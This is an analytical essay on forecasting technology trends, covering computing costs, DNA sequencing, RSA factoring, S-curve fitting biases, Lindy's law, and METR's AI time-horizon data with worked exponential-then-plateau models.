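Computing before electronics is a good test case for a change in growth rate, because growth was slow and then sped up enormously. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected the price and speed of 253 devices, from clerks with pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He then calculated the inflation-adjusted cost of this power, including equipment and operating costs.

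In Nordhaus's fit, the cost of computing fell by only 0.6% a year before 1945. The median device of the 1960s cost about 1/2,700 as much per unit of computing power as the median device of 1900 to 1939. Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates, so at the pre-1945 rate that drop would have taken ln(2,700) / 0.006, or about 1,300 years. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 1939 would have expected the costs of the 1960s in about the year 3250.

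Error bars would not have helped a forecaster much. The estimated decline of 0.6% a year has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. A decline two standard errors faster would be 2.6% a year and put the crossing at about 2240, while at two standard errors slower, costs rise and the crossing never happens. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, had earlier fitted a smaller set of devices and found that computing became about 1.5% a year more expensive between 1850 and 1940, which also gives no crossing date.

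Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. Nordhaus warns that estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three. At 0.6% growth a year, a threefold error in the starting level moves the date by more than 180 years.

Electronic computers also brought a jump in level. Not all the new machines looked promising. By the 2002 figures, the Harvard Mark I of 1944, which used electrical relays, cost almost as much per calculation as a clerk working by hand. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes and appeared two years later, cut the cost per calculation nearly 80-fold compared with the typical mechanical calculator of 1940.

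That jump alone would have brought the costs of the 1960s forward by about 730 years, but only to the twenty-sixth century. From 1945 to 1955, however, the cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 45% a year. At this rate, a 2,700-fold gain takes under 18 years, so computing would have reached those costs in about 1963 even without the jump. Combining the two data sets is rough, but the change in growth rate clearly mattered far more than the jump.

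### Was the acceleration smooth?

A break like this makes growth look faster than exponential on a chart that covers enough time. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that every relevant measure of performance appears to improve superexponentially if the record is long enough. Some of the growth curves it considers become infinite at a finite date. Nordhaus's fitted rates suggest that growth was less regular than these curves.

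| Period | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 116 years, but statistically indistinguishable from no change |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| After 1995 | 1.1 years |

Costs fell more slowly in each of the three periods after 1955 than in the period before it. The accelerations that stand out statistically came around 1945 and 1985. Nordhaus could not find the cause of the slowdown between them. A smooth curve through all these points would show growth speeding up when it was slowing down.

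The most recent rate is also an unreliable basis for a forecast. A thousandfold gain takes 32 years at the pace of 1975 to 1985 and 9 years at the pace of the following decade, so forecasts of the time required, made ten years apart, would have differed by a factor of more than three. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly when they included new types of chips and cloud computing, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

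In 2002, Nordhaus extrapolated from the fast growth of the time, when computing power per dollar was rising about 80% a year. He calculated that a machine capable of 10^15 operations a second, his estimate of a human brain's capacity, would cost about $2,000 by 2025. Nvidia's $2,000 graphics card of 2025 performs only about a tenth as many at ordinary 32-bit precision, even though it is a specialised chip and his data covered general-purpose processors.

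### Reading a genome

The cost of DNA sequencing shows how hard it can be to tell a jump from a change in growth rate. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked what its sequencing centres spent to read a human-sized genome. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures up to October 2007 come from machines using the Sanger method, which reads DNA in stretches of 500 to 600 bases (the letters of the genetic code). From January 2008 they come from second-generation machines, which read much shorter stretches but process huge numbers of them at once.

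DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's data, gives a cost per genome of about $95 million in September 2001, $3 million in January 2008 and $500 in 2022. Between the first two dates, the cost fell 42% a year. The January 2008 figure already comes from the new machines, so 42% overstates the old rate of decline. If the switch had halved the cost by then, a genome would have cost $6 million on the older machines, and the old rate would have been 35% a year.

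At 42%, the old trend reaches $500 in late 2023. At 35%, starting from $6 million, it reaches $500 in 2029. The actual cost reached $500 in 2022, so the breakthrough brought that date forward by one to seven years. That is surprisingly little for what DataHub calls one of the most dramatic cost curves ever recorded.

The saving was larger at first. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* puts the steepest fall, about three orders of magnitude, between 2007 and 2011. Starting from $6 million, that would have brought the cost to about $6,000. At 35% a year, the old methods would have become about six times cheaper over those four years, so the new ones supplied an extra factor of about 170. By the jump formula, that equals almost twelve years of progress at the old rate. But from 2011 to 2022 the cost fell from about $6,000 to $500, or only about 20% a year.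 This was slower than before the burst, and it erased about five of the twelve years gained.

In 2011 a forecaster could easily have read the previous four years as a new growth rate. Extended to 2022, a thousandfold fall every four years gives a cost of less than a hundredth of a cent per genome. Treating those four years as a one-time jump and returning to the old 35% rate gives about $50, which is too low by a factor of ten instead of by a factor of millions. The forecaster could not have used a statistical test on four years of data to tell which reading was right. It would have helped to ask whether the new machines could still improve much or had already made their main gain by processing DNA in parallel.

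The size of the jump also depends on the measure. The new machines read shorter stretches of DNA, which are harder to assemble, so NHGRI assumed that the most common ones had to read each part of the genome 30 times, compared with six times for the Sanger method. The cost of raw sequence therefore fell five times further than the cost of a genome. When costs fall 35% a year, a fivefold drop takes nearly four years.

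The task also became easier. NHGRI's figures since 2008 are for sequencing a human genome with a finished one as a guide. A species without such a guide requires more sequencing. Part of the apparent improvement in the machines therefore comes from the easier task, which the completion of the first human genome made possible.

Newer figures are difficult to add to the series because, as NHGRI cautions, companies and research institutions count costs in different ways. NHGRI's figures include labour, administration, overheads and three years' depreciation of the equipment. Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced in October that its latest materials would enable a $60 genome. If that figure were comparable with NHGRI's for 2022, the cost would have fallen almost 40% a year since then, slightly faster than before the breakthrough.

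### Forty quadrillion years

A forecaster who tracks only hardware growth will miss any drop in how much hardware a task requires. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means splitting a large number into its two prime factors. In 1977 its inventors published a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, and Scientific American printed an estimate that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers sharing the work over the internet factored it in 1994, after eight months.

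Cheaper computers account for little of this gap. Nordhaus's fitted rates imply that the cost of computing fell about 4,500-fold between 1977 and 1994, but the estimate was too long by a factor of about 6 × 10^16. People therefore often cite the case as an example of mathematics overturning a hardware forecast.

Most of the gap, however, comes from the estimate itself. In 1978 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the inventors of RSA, published a formula for the number of operations that the best known method would take to factor a number n:

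e^√(ln n × ln ln n)

For a 129-digit number, this is about 6 × 10^17 operations, or some 20,000 years on a computer that performs a million operations a second. The magazine's figure was about two trillion times longer. The volunteers used a newer method, the quadratic sieve, and needed about 5,000 years of work by a computer that executes a million instructions a second. That is a quarter of the time, but the new method reduced the work by more than a factor of four, because each operation on such long numbers takes many instructions. Still, a careful forecaster in 1978 could already have seen that a few thousand much faster computers would make the job feasible.

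Estimates for quantum computers have changed in a similar way, though by smaller factors. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A large enough quantum computer could factor the 2,048-bit numbers that many systems use today. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million imperfect qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimated number of qubits to fewer than a million, with a running time of less than a week and the same assumptions about how often the hardware makes errors.

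If the number of qubits in the largest machine grew 40% a year, this twentyfold reduction would bring the crossing date forward by nine years. If it grew 15% a year, the date would come forward by 21 years. The reduction comes entirely from better algorithms and error correction, and any progress in the machines themselves would bring the date closer still.

However, the newer design takes a week instead of eight hours, which is 21 times as long, so the number of qubits multiplied by the hours they run may have hardly changed. The first successful attack could come years earlier, but an attacker who wanted to break many keys would gain much less. As with sequencing, the size of the breakthrough depends on what the forecaster counts.

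### Can successors keep an exponential going?

All these cases involve a new method that was not part of the earlier trend. Kurzweil bases his case for very long exponentials on such replacements. His chart of computation since 1900 covers five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each follows an S-curve, and before its growth stops, another technology takes over. Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns and expects it to last through many more replacements.

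On this view, the physical limits of silicon don't limit computing, just as those of the vacuum tube didn't. There are also good economic reasons to expect replacements. A company whose main product has stopped improving can gain a great deal by switching to a new technology, and better computers help engineers design the next generation. Computing may also be unusually suited to sustained growth, because engineers can increase performance by adding more copies of the same small part, whereas fitting a car with many small engines wouldn't make it vastly more efficient.

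A succession of S-curves produces steady exponential growth only if the size of each improvement and the interval between technologies stay the same, or if changes in one offset changes in the other. Suppose each new technology eventually improves performance by a factor C, and a new one arrives every D years. The long-run logarithmic growth rate is then ln(C) / D. If each technology improves performance 1,000-fold and successors come every 20 years, performance grows 41% a year. If they come every 40 years, it grows 19% a year. For growth to accelerate, as Kurzweil claims it does, successors must come faster or bring larger gains.

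In Nordhaus's history of computing, new hardware technologies appear at irregular intervals. The first electromechanical device in his data dates from 1902, the first relay machine from 1939, the first vacuum-tube machine from 1942, the first transistor machine from 1956 and the first microprocessor from 1971. The gaps are 37, 3, 14 and 15 years. His data then run to 2006 without another technology replacing the microprocessor.

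The cost of computing fell more than four-million-fold between the median device of the 1970s and that of 2000 to 2006. That drop accounts for over half of the orders of magnitude gained since 1900 to 1939. Electromechanical machines had been on sale for almost forty years before 1940 without setting off comparable growth.

Kurzweil could reply that the microprocessor was a series of replacements. Engineers changed the insulating material, the shape of the transistor and the number of cores, and each change extended the trend. That description is fair, but it makes the argument harder to test. If any improvement can count as a new S-curve, a continuing trend always confirms the argument, and any stall can be explained as a delay before the next curve. To give a date, a forecaster still has to predict which successor will come, when it will arrive and how much it will add.

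### What decides when a successor arrives

A new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, at least in cost. If it starts a factor of H behind and its logarithmic growth rate exceeds the old technology's by d per year, it catches up in ln(H) / d years. For example, a technology that starts a factor of 100 behind and improves 40% a year catches up in 16 years if the old one is improving 5% a year, but takes 62 years if the old one is still improving 30% a year.

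This supports part of Kurzweil's argument, because a slowdown in the old technology lets its replacement catch up sooner. But the replacement does not make up for the slowdown. In the 16-year case, users get only 5% growth until the replacement catches up, however fast it improves before then. The overall trend stays exponential only if engineers start developing the replacement long before the old technology slows down. Bell Labs physicists invented the transistor in 1947, and by Nordhaus's dates it entered computers between 1953 and 1956, when vacuum tubes were still improving. By contrast, heat-assisted disks reached customers about fifteen years after their planned date, and disk density grew slowly in the meantime.

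Bringing a successor to market also takes money. The cost of a factory for the newest chips has doubled about every four years (Rock's law), which chipmakers could afford because their market grew too. At that rate, a factory would cost about a thousand times as much in forty years and over 30 million times as much in a century. Long before then, chipmakers would need a successor that is cheaper to manufacture and performs better. If the market stops growing, that can delay a replacement even if it works in the laboratory.

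Some trends have gone without a successor for decades. Processor clock speed has hardly risen since 2005, and manufacturers have added cores instead. The extra cores count as a successor in a forecast of total operations per second, but not in a forecast of clock speed. Likewise, flash has overtaken disk in density but not in cost per byte. A forecast for a function, such as storing a byte as cheaply as possible, can outlast any one device, unlike a forecast for a disk platter.

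Even a function with a large market can go a very long time without a breakthrough that lowers its cost. Farmer and Lafond report that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a lasting trend, and that coal costs about as much today as it did in 1890. Nuclear power became commercial in 1956 but did not start an exponential decline in the price of electricity, and the cost of nuclear power in the United States rose by a factor of two or three.

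The price of solar modules fell exponentially, from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, adjusted for inflation. That is a decrease by a factor of about 2,330. But the starting price was so high that solar electricity still cost around 18 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2013, more than three times the US Department of Energy's target of 5 cents.

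## Can a plateau be seen before it arrives?

Solar modules became over two thousand times cheaper without settling at a minimum price, while processor clock speeds stalled within a few years of their fastest growth. A forecaster in the middle of such a trend would have trouble telling from the growth data whether a plateau is coming. On the standard S-curve, a technology approaching a ceiling is already slowing down, but for most of its history the slowdown is too small to notice.

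### Ninety percent of full speed

The logistic curve, the most common S-curve, has the formula

y(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where y(t) is the level at time t, C is the ceiling and k is the logarithmic growth rate that the technology would have without a ceiling. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when the level reaches half of C. Before it, each year adds more than the year before. After it, each year adds less. At any level N, the growth rate is

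k × (1 − N/C)

so growth loses speed in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has used up. For a technology that would grow 15% a year without a ceiling, the formula gives these rates:

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth a year | Distance from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.8% | 33 years before |
| 10% | 13.4% | 16 years before |
| 25% | 11.1% | 8 years before |
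| 50% | 7.2% | 0 |
| 90% | 1.4% | 16 years after |

The effect on the level is just as small. At a tenth of its ceiling, a technology on a logistic curve is exactly 10% below where unlimited growth would have put it. In Farmer and Lafond's cost data, a typical yearly shock is about 15% for solar modules and about a third for disk storage, so one ordinary year can hide that entire shortfall. Twenty years of their disk data determine the growth rate only to within about 12%, so a forecaster could not distinguish growth at 90% of the unlimited rate from growth at the full rate, even if it stayed at 90% for all twenty years.

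A ceiling at ten times today's level therefore fits the past almost as well as one at a thousand times. A hundredfold gain is impossible under the lower ceiling but takes about 34 years under the higher one, if growth before any slowdown is 15% a year.

Real technologies also may not follow a logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replaced the bracket in the growth formula with a general damping term, which can fall from one to zero in any pattern as the level rises. In one of their examples, the term stays at exactly one until the level reaches half the ceiling. Growth is purely exponential until then, so even unlimited perfect measurements from that period would not show where it will stop. In another example, several curves are identical up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights.

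Clock speed came close to the first example, growing fastest just before it stalled. The ceiling on a new product's sales can be hard to see for a different reason. The early buyers are enthusiasts, and if the majority behaves differently, early sales can't be used to predict how many people will eventually buy.

### Fitting half a curve

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how accurately the fits recover the ceiling. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be less than 20% off, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same 20% error with 95% confidence.

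A 20% error in level would be excellent accuracy for a hardware forecast, since at 15% growth it amounts to little more than a year. But the rule requires data covering the first half of the curve, up to the inflection point, where the growth rate has already halved. It therefore applies only once the slowdown is visible, too late to give advance warning. It also assumes that the data come from a logistic curve.

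Forecasters also can't easily tell whether their data cover half the curve, which is the condition for estimating the ceiling accurately. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the true inflection point arrived, the fitted one stayed close to the date of the forecast, so the data seemed to cover half the curve before they did.

Early data determine the growth rate well but barely constrain the ceiling, so small random dips can pull the fitted ceiling down towards the latest measurements. Estimates of the ceiling tend to settle near twice the current level. Modis, who had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 curves over 22 years, found that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its settings allow. He compensates by running several fits that weight the data differently and keeping the one with the highest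 ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to his critics that this was within the error he should have expected.

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its inflection point, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88, which improved to 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. But the procedure assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, so guessing the middle of that range without any data would have given exactly the right answer. The test supports the idea that estimates tend to be too low and that knowing the growth rate helps, but it is no evidence that five early points can locate a ceiling that might be anywhere across several orders of magnitude.

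The forecast also depends on which quantity is plotted. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He thinks the choice between them depends on whether the company is a passing phenomenon or will last, which the revenue figures can't show.

### Plateaus that forecasters called too early

The bias towards an early end also appears in real forecasts. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander collected cases of trends that continued after forecasters had expected them to level off. UN demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed additions of solar power levelling off, but they kept growing. The agency presents these projections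 as scenarios under stated policies, but many readers use them as forecasts.

Sandberg and colleagues add two examples. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970 and did not pass that record until 2018. World production kept rising while later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak. In July 2020, Wang and colleagues combined a logistic model with machine learning and forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

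These failures have different causes. The oil forecasters were right that oil is finite, but they could infer little about the date from that. The epidemic forecasters fitted the first wave and did not model the second and third.

Solar costs are the best-documented case. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examines 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would leave costs at 77% of their original level and the most optimistic ones at about 54%, while the actual decline left them at 20%.

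Many of the models behind such projections included floor costs, which are minimum prices the modellers set for a technology. A floor cost limits how much a dollar can buy, so these were exponential-then-plateau models with the plateau fixed in advance. Solar prices repeatedly fell below the assumed floors. When prices fall 15% a year, they reach a floor set at half the current price in just over four years. Modellers had also relied on old data and capped how fast solar power could spread, so the floors explain only part of the error.

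Expert caution probably contributed too. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast that prices will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar prices had just done so. He also thought prices might still hit a floor. They had risen slightly in early 2021, when polysilicon became expensive. But pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) reports that solar modules and batteries were still getting cheaper faster than projections assumed.

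A plain extrapolation would have been more accurate than the models with floors, but it would also have overestimated the price. Extending Farmer and Lafond's 2013 price of $0.82 per watt at their rate of decline of 10% a year gives about $0.25 in 2025, when modules on the world market cost roughly $0.10.

Alexander picked his cases because they were failures, so they can't show how often forecasts of a plateau fail. Someone could compile a list of equally bad forecasts that missed a plateau, including those of 20-gigahertz Intel processors and the petabyte disk drive. The two lists suggest that the recent curve is a poor guide to when growth will stop, whether the forecaster expects a plateau or continued growth.

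### A ceiling that lasted a few weeks

Alexander's main example is a forecast about AI. The research organisation METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates each AI model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

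In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models released just before and after the inflection date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted curve's ceiling was roughly 200 minutes.

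| Model | Added to METR's series | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit | November 2025 | 173 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR published its figure for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but the model is not among the 15 models they used. The figure alone could not have refuted their curve, because its error range on the original tasks runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, according to METR's announcement of *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

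Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with a ceiling of 200 minutes. METR measured it on a larger set of tasks, which had raised the horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5, by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 310 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the public tasks and got 7 hours and 11 minutes, which is still well above the adjusted ceiling.

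The fit failed for reasons we would expect from the simulations. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, not in logarithms, so the few longest horizons determined the shape of the curve and the early models hardly affected it. Their curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by 18, but this comparison favours the logistic curve because METR fits logarithms, as Ge and colleagues acknowledged. The 13-minute difference is also small compared with the error range for GPT-5 alone, which ran from 68 to 281 minutes. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit logistic curves because small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings.

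Alexander leaves out how modest Ge and colleagues' claim was. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one. They also proposed a second forecasting model, in which an AI model's time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for its basic abilities and one for its training to reason step by step. The inflection points of the two curves fell in November 2024 and June 2026, and the combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Growth then levelled off unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. This is a better argument than the single curve because it gives a reason for the slowdown that people can examine separately.

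METR's original exponential was also too low, though by less. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 gives about 400 minutes for February 2026, but METR found 720 minutes (12 hours) for Opus 4.6. Doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, gives almost 900 minutes.

Growth since then is hard to determine. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If the series flattens at this level, the models may still be improving, but the tests may lack tasks hard enough to show it.

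The choice of measure can also make steady progress appear to slow partway through. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If ability improved steadily, METR's chart would show fast progress through the easier range and slower progress afterwards, which someone could mistake for the approach to a plateau.

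### As long again

Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must end and that the best way to predict the end is to understand the process. For a trend that nobody understands, he suggests using Lindy's law and expecting the trend to continue for as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted A years. It will end within the next T years only if more than A/(A + T) of its life is already over, and the chance of that is

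1 − A/(A + T)

When T equals A, this probability is one half, so the trend has an even chance of lasting as long again. Alexander dates the rapid growth of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years, which is correct because 1 − 7/9 ≈ 0.22. Another seven years is the median, though he describes it as what to expect "on average". The average under this rule is infinite, because a small share of trends last enormously long. The 95% range for a seven-year-old trend runs from about nine more weeks to 273 more years.

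Clock speed and disk density provide a rough test. The chances in the last column come from applying the formula at the date given.

| Trend | Date of forecast | Even odds of ending by | Growth actually slowed | Chance the rule gave of a slowdown by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, rising since 1971 | 1985 | 1999 | 2005 | 59% |
| Clock speed, rising since 1971 | 2001 | 2031 | 2005 | 12% |
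| Disk density, rising since 1956 | 1980 | 2004 | 2011 | 56% |
| Disk density, rising since 1956 | 2001 | 2046 | 2011 | 18% |
| Disk capacity, doubling yearly since 1997 | 2002 | 2007 | about 2003 | 17% |

These cases don't refute the rule, since events with a 12% to 18% chance do happen, and so few related cases can't test a probability anyway. But the rule's forecasts late in a trend's life are decades off and always will be, because the predicted remaining time grows with the trend's age. Someone who follows the rule will therefore never predict that a plateau is near. In 2004, a year before clock speeds stalled, someone using it would have predicted another 33 years of growth.

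The result also depends on when the trend began. If the AI trend started in 2019, it has a 22% chance of ending within two years. If the relevant trend is the faster growth since 2024, it was little more than two years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance is almost one half. Similarly, a forecaster in 2002 would have put the median end of the disk density trend at 2048 if they counted from 1956, or at 2007 if they counted from the start of the surge in 1997.

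A deeper problem is that the rule gives a very different forecast when applied to a trend's level instead of its age. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if a forecaster knows nothing about the ceiling, similar reasoning suggests it is about twice the current level. For a trend that has grown 15% a year for fifty years, Lindy's law gives another fifty years of growth, or roughly a thousandfold gain. The version for levels gives one more doubling, which takes about five years at the same rate. Both are supposed to assume nothing, but their forecasts differ by a factor of about 500. Sandberg and colleagues consider the time version more defensible, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, not the middle. They still advise caution, citing the physicist Carlton Caves's criticism of this kind of reasoning.

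The assumption that people ask at a random moment is also doubtful. They tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become spectacular, or when engineers have begun to worry about it. Those who asked about clock speed in 2001 already knew that processors were getting too hot. The rule's 12% was far too low for them because it doesn't take that information into account.

### Looking for the ceiling elsewhere

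In 2001, the growth data for clock speed showed no sign of a coming plateau. Gelsinger based his warning on the power that processors used, and Thompson and Best based their warning about disks on the stability of magnetic grains. In both cases, the engineers looked at something that growth was using up and asked how much was left.

A plateau is easiest to foresee when the limit on the resource behind the growth is fixed. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and the ceiling is lower still in simple epidemic models. If each infected person infects R₀ others at the start, the population reaches herd immunity once a share of 1 − 1/R₀ has caught the disease, which is half for an R₀ of 2 and two thirds for an R₀ of 3. Sandberg and colleagues note that early estimates of R₀ are very uncertain, and that R₀ changes when people react to the forecast. They also discuss a rule of thumb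 that predictions become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. The researchers who proposed it had badly underestimated their own ceilings, so the rule is useful only if the ceiling comes from something other than fitting a curve to the same data.

Limits move more often in hardware because engineers change the design or tolerate more noise and leakage, as they did when disks and transistors passed their predicted limits. A calculated limit is therefore stronger evidence of a coming plateau if it holds for any design than if it depends on today's materials.

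Splitting past growth into its sources can reveal a slowdown even when the final ceiling is unknown. Moore did this in 1975, when he saw that packing components more tightly could add little more growth. Ge and colleagues try something similar for AI with a two-part model, but they estimated both parts from the same 15 AI models' results on METR's tasks, with no independent measurement of either. Testing their model would require separate evidence on how far training for reasoning can still go, a question they leave to AI experts.

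The spread of earlier technologies also gives evidence about where a new one will plateau. Wagenvoort's Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), identifies biases in the usual ways of estimating S-curves and bases its forecasts of energy technologies on regularities in how past ones spread. The forecaster first estimates a ceiling from past technologies, then adjusts it using data on the new one. This reduces the bias towards forecasting an early plateau, provided that the new technology resembles the old ones.

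Even without such evidence, a fitted ceiling has some use. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of the ceiling made before the inflection point as a lower bound, at least if the damping grows steadily or faster as the level rises. Read that way, the curve fitted to METR's data correctly implied that horizons would reach at least 200 minutes.

Some ceilings depend on money more than physics. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and has stood for decades at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. According to Alexander, a good engineer could have calculated the limit of the last engine type, but predicting that the record would stay there also required an economist to see that no country had enough reason to pay for the next type.

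## How is an exponential-then-plateau forecast built?

A growth curve reveals very little about its own ceiling, so forecasters have to estimate the ceiling in some other way and allow for being wrong about it. An exponential-then-plateau model does this with four inputs:

1. A range of growth rates, with a probability for each.
2. A range of ceilings, as multiples of today's level, also with probabilities.
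3. A rule for the slowdown. Growth can stop dead at the ceiling (a sharp cap) or fade as the level approaches it, as on a logistic curve.
4. The chance that a new technology lifts the ceiling, with the delay and the size of the lift.

Each scenario combines a growth rate, g, with a ceiling. If growth stays exponential until it hits the ceiling, the wait for a required gain R is ln(R) / ln(1 + g), or "never" if R is above the ceiling. The forecaster then adds up the probabilities of the scenarios that have reached R by each date. For wide ranges of growth rates and ceilings, a computer draws thousands of random scenarios (Monte Carlo simulation) and does the same arithmetic for each.

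### A millionfold gain, by hand

Suppose a project needs a millionfold gain. Growth is 15, 25 or 40% a year, and the ceiling is 10^4, 10^7 or 10^10 times today's level. All nine combinations are equally likely.

| Growth a year | No ceiling | Ceiling 10^4 | Ceiling 10^7 | Ceiling 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99 years | never | 99 years | 99 years |
| 25% | 62 years | never | 62 years | 62 years |
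| 40% | 41 years | never | 41 years | 41 years |

Without a ceiling, the median wait is 62 years and the project is certain to become possible within a century. With the ceilings, the median rises to 99 years, and the project never becomes possible in a third of the scenarios. The median is the fifth of the nine sorted results, with "never" counted as later than any date: 41, 41, 62, 62, 99, 99, never, never, never.

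The median among the scenarios that do arrive is still 62 years, but a forecaster who published only that number would hide the third of scenarios that never arrive.

A pure exponential predicts a date for every target. At 25% annual growth, a thousandfold gain takes 31 years, a gain of 10^8 takes 83 and a gain of 10^12 takes 124. With the three ceilings, the thousandfold gain is reached in every scenario, the gain of 10^8 in a third of them, and the gain of 10^12 in none, so the forecast for that last target is that this technology will never reach it.

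### Adding a successor

Meyer and Ausubel's *Carrying capacity* (1999) extended the logistic curve so that its ceiling also rises along an S-curve as new technologies spread. A single rise in the ceiling appeared to fit the population histories of England and Japan.

As a simplified example, suppose a successor technology arrives on average 30 years after growth stops, raises the ceiling by a factor of 10^4, and improves at the old rate. At 40% annual growth, performance reaches the old cap after 27 years, stalls for an average of 30, and takes another 14 to make the remaining hundredfold gain, for a total of 71 years. The total is 92 years at 25% growth and 129 at 15%. Without a successor, performance would never reach the target at any of these rates, so adding one turns "never" into an average delay of 30 years.

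If every delay were exactly 30 years, the overall median would be 71 years. But delays vary. If a successor has about one chance in 30 of appearing each year, half of the delays are shorter than 21 years and one in twenty is longer than 90. The median then falls to 62 years, which happens to match the median with no ceiling. The later dates still differ. After a century, the project is certain to be possible in the pure exponential model, but with a ceiling and random delays there is a 15% chance that it is not yet possible.

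This version also assumes that every stalled technology gets a successor. If half never do, the project still never gets the hardware it needs in one scenario in six. If each successor raises the ceiling only tenfold, the project needs two of them, and the average delay doubles to 60 years.

### Which assumption matters most?

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Version of the model | Median wait | Chance within 100 years | Chance of never |
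|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 62 years | 100% | 0% |
| Three ceilings, sharp cap | 99 years | 67% | 33% |
| Same, but growth is known to be 25% | 62 years | 67% | 33% |
| Same, with a logistic fade | 99 years | 67% | 33% |
| Same, with an early fade | 151 years | 33% | 33% |
| Same, but the lowest ceiling has a 60% chance | none | 40% | 60% |
| Successor after 30 years on average | 62 years | 85% | 0% |
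| Successor after 100 years on average | 81 years | 75% | 0% |

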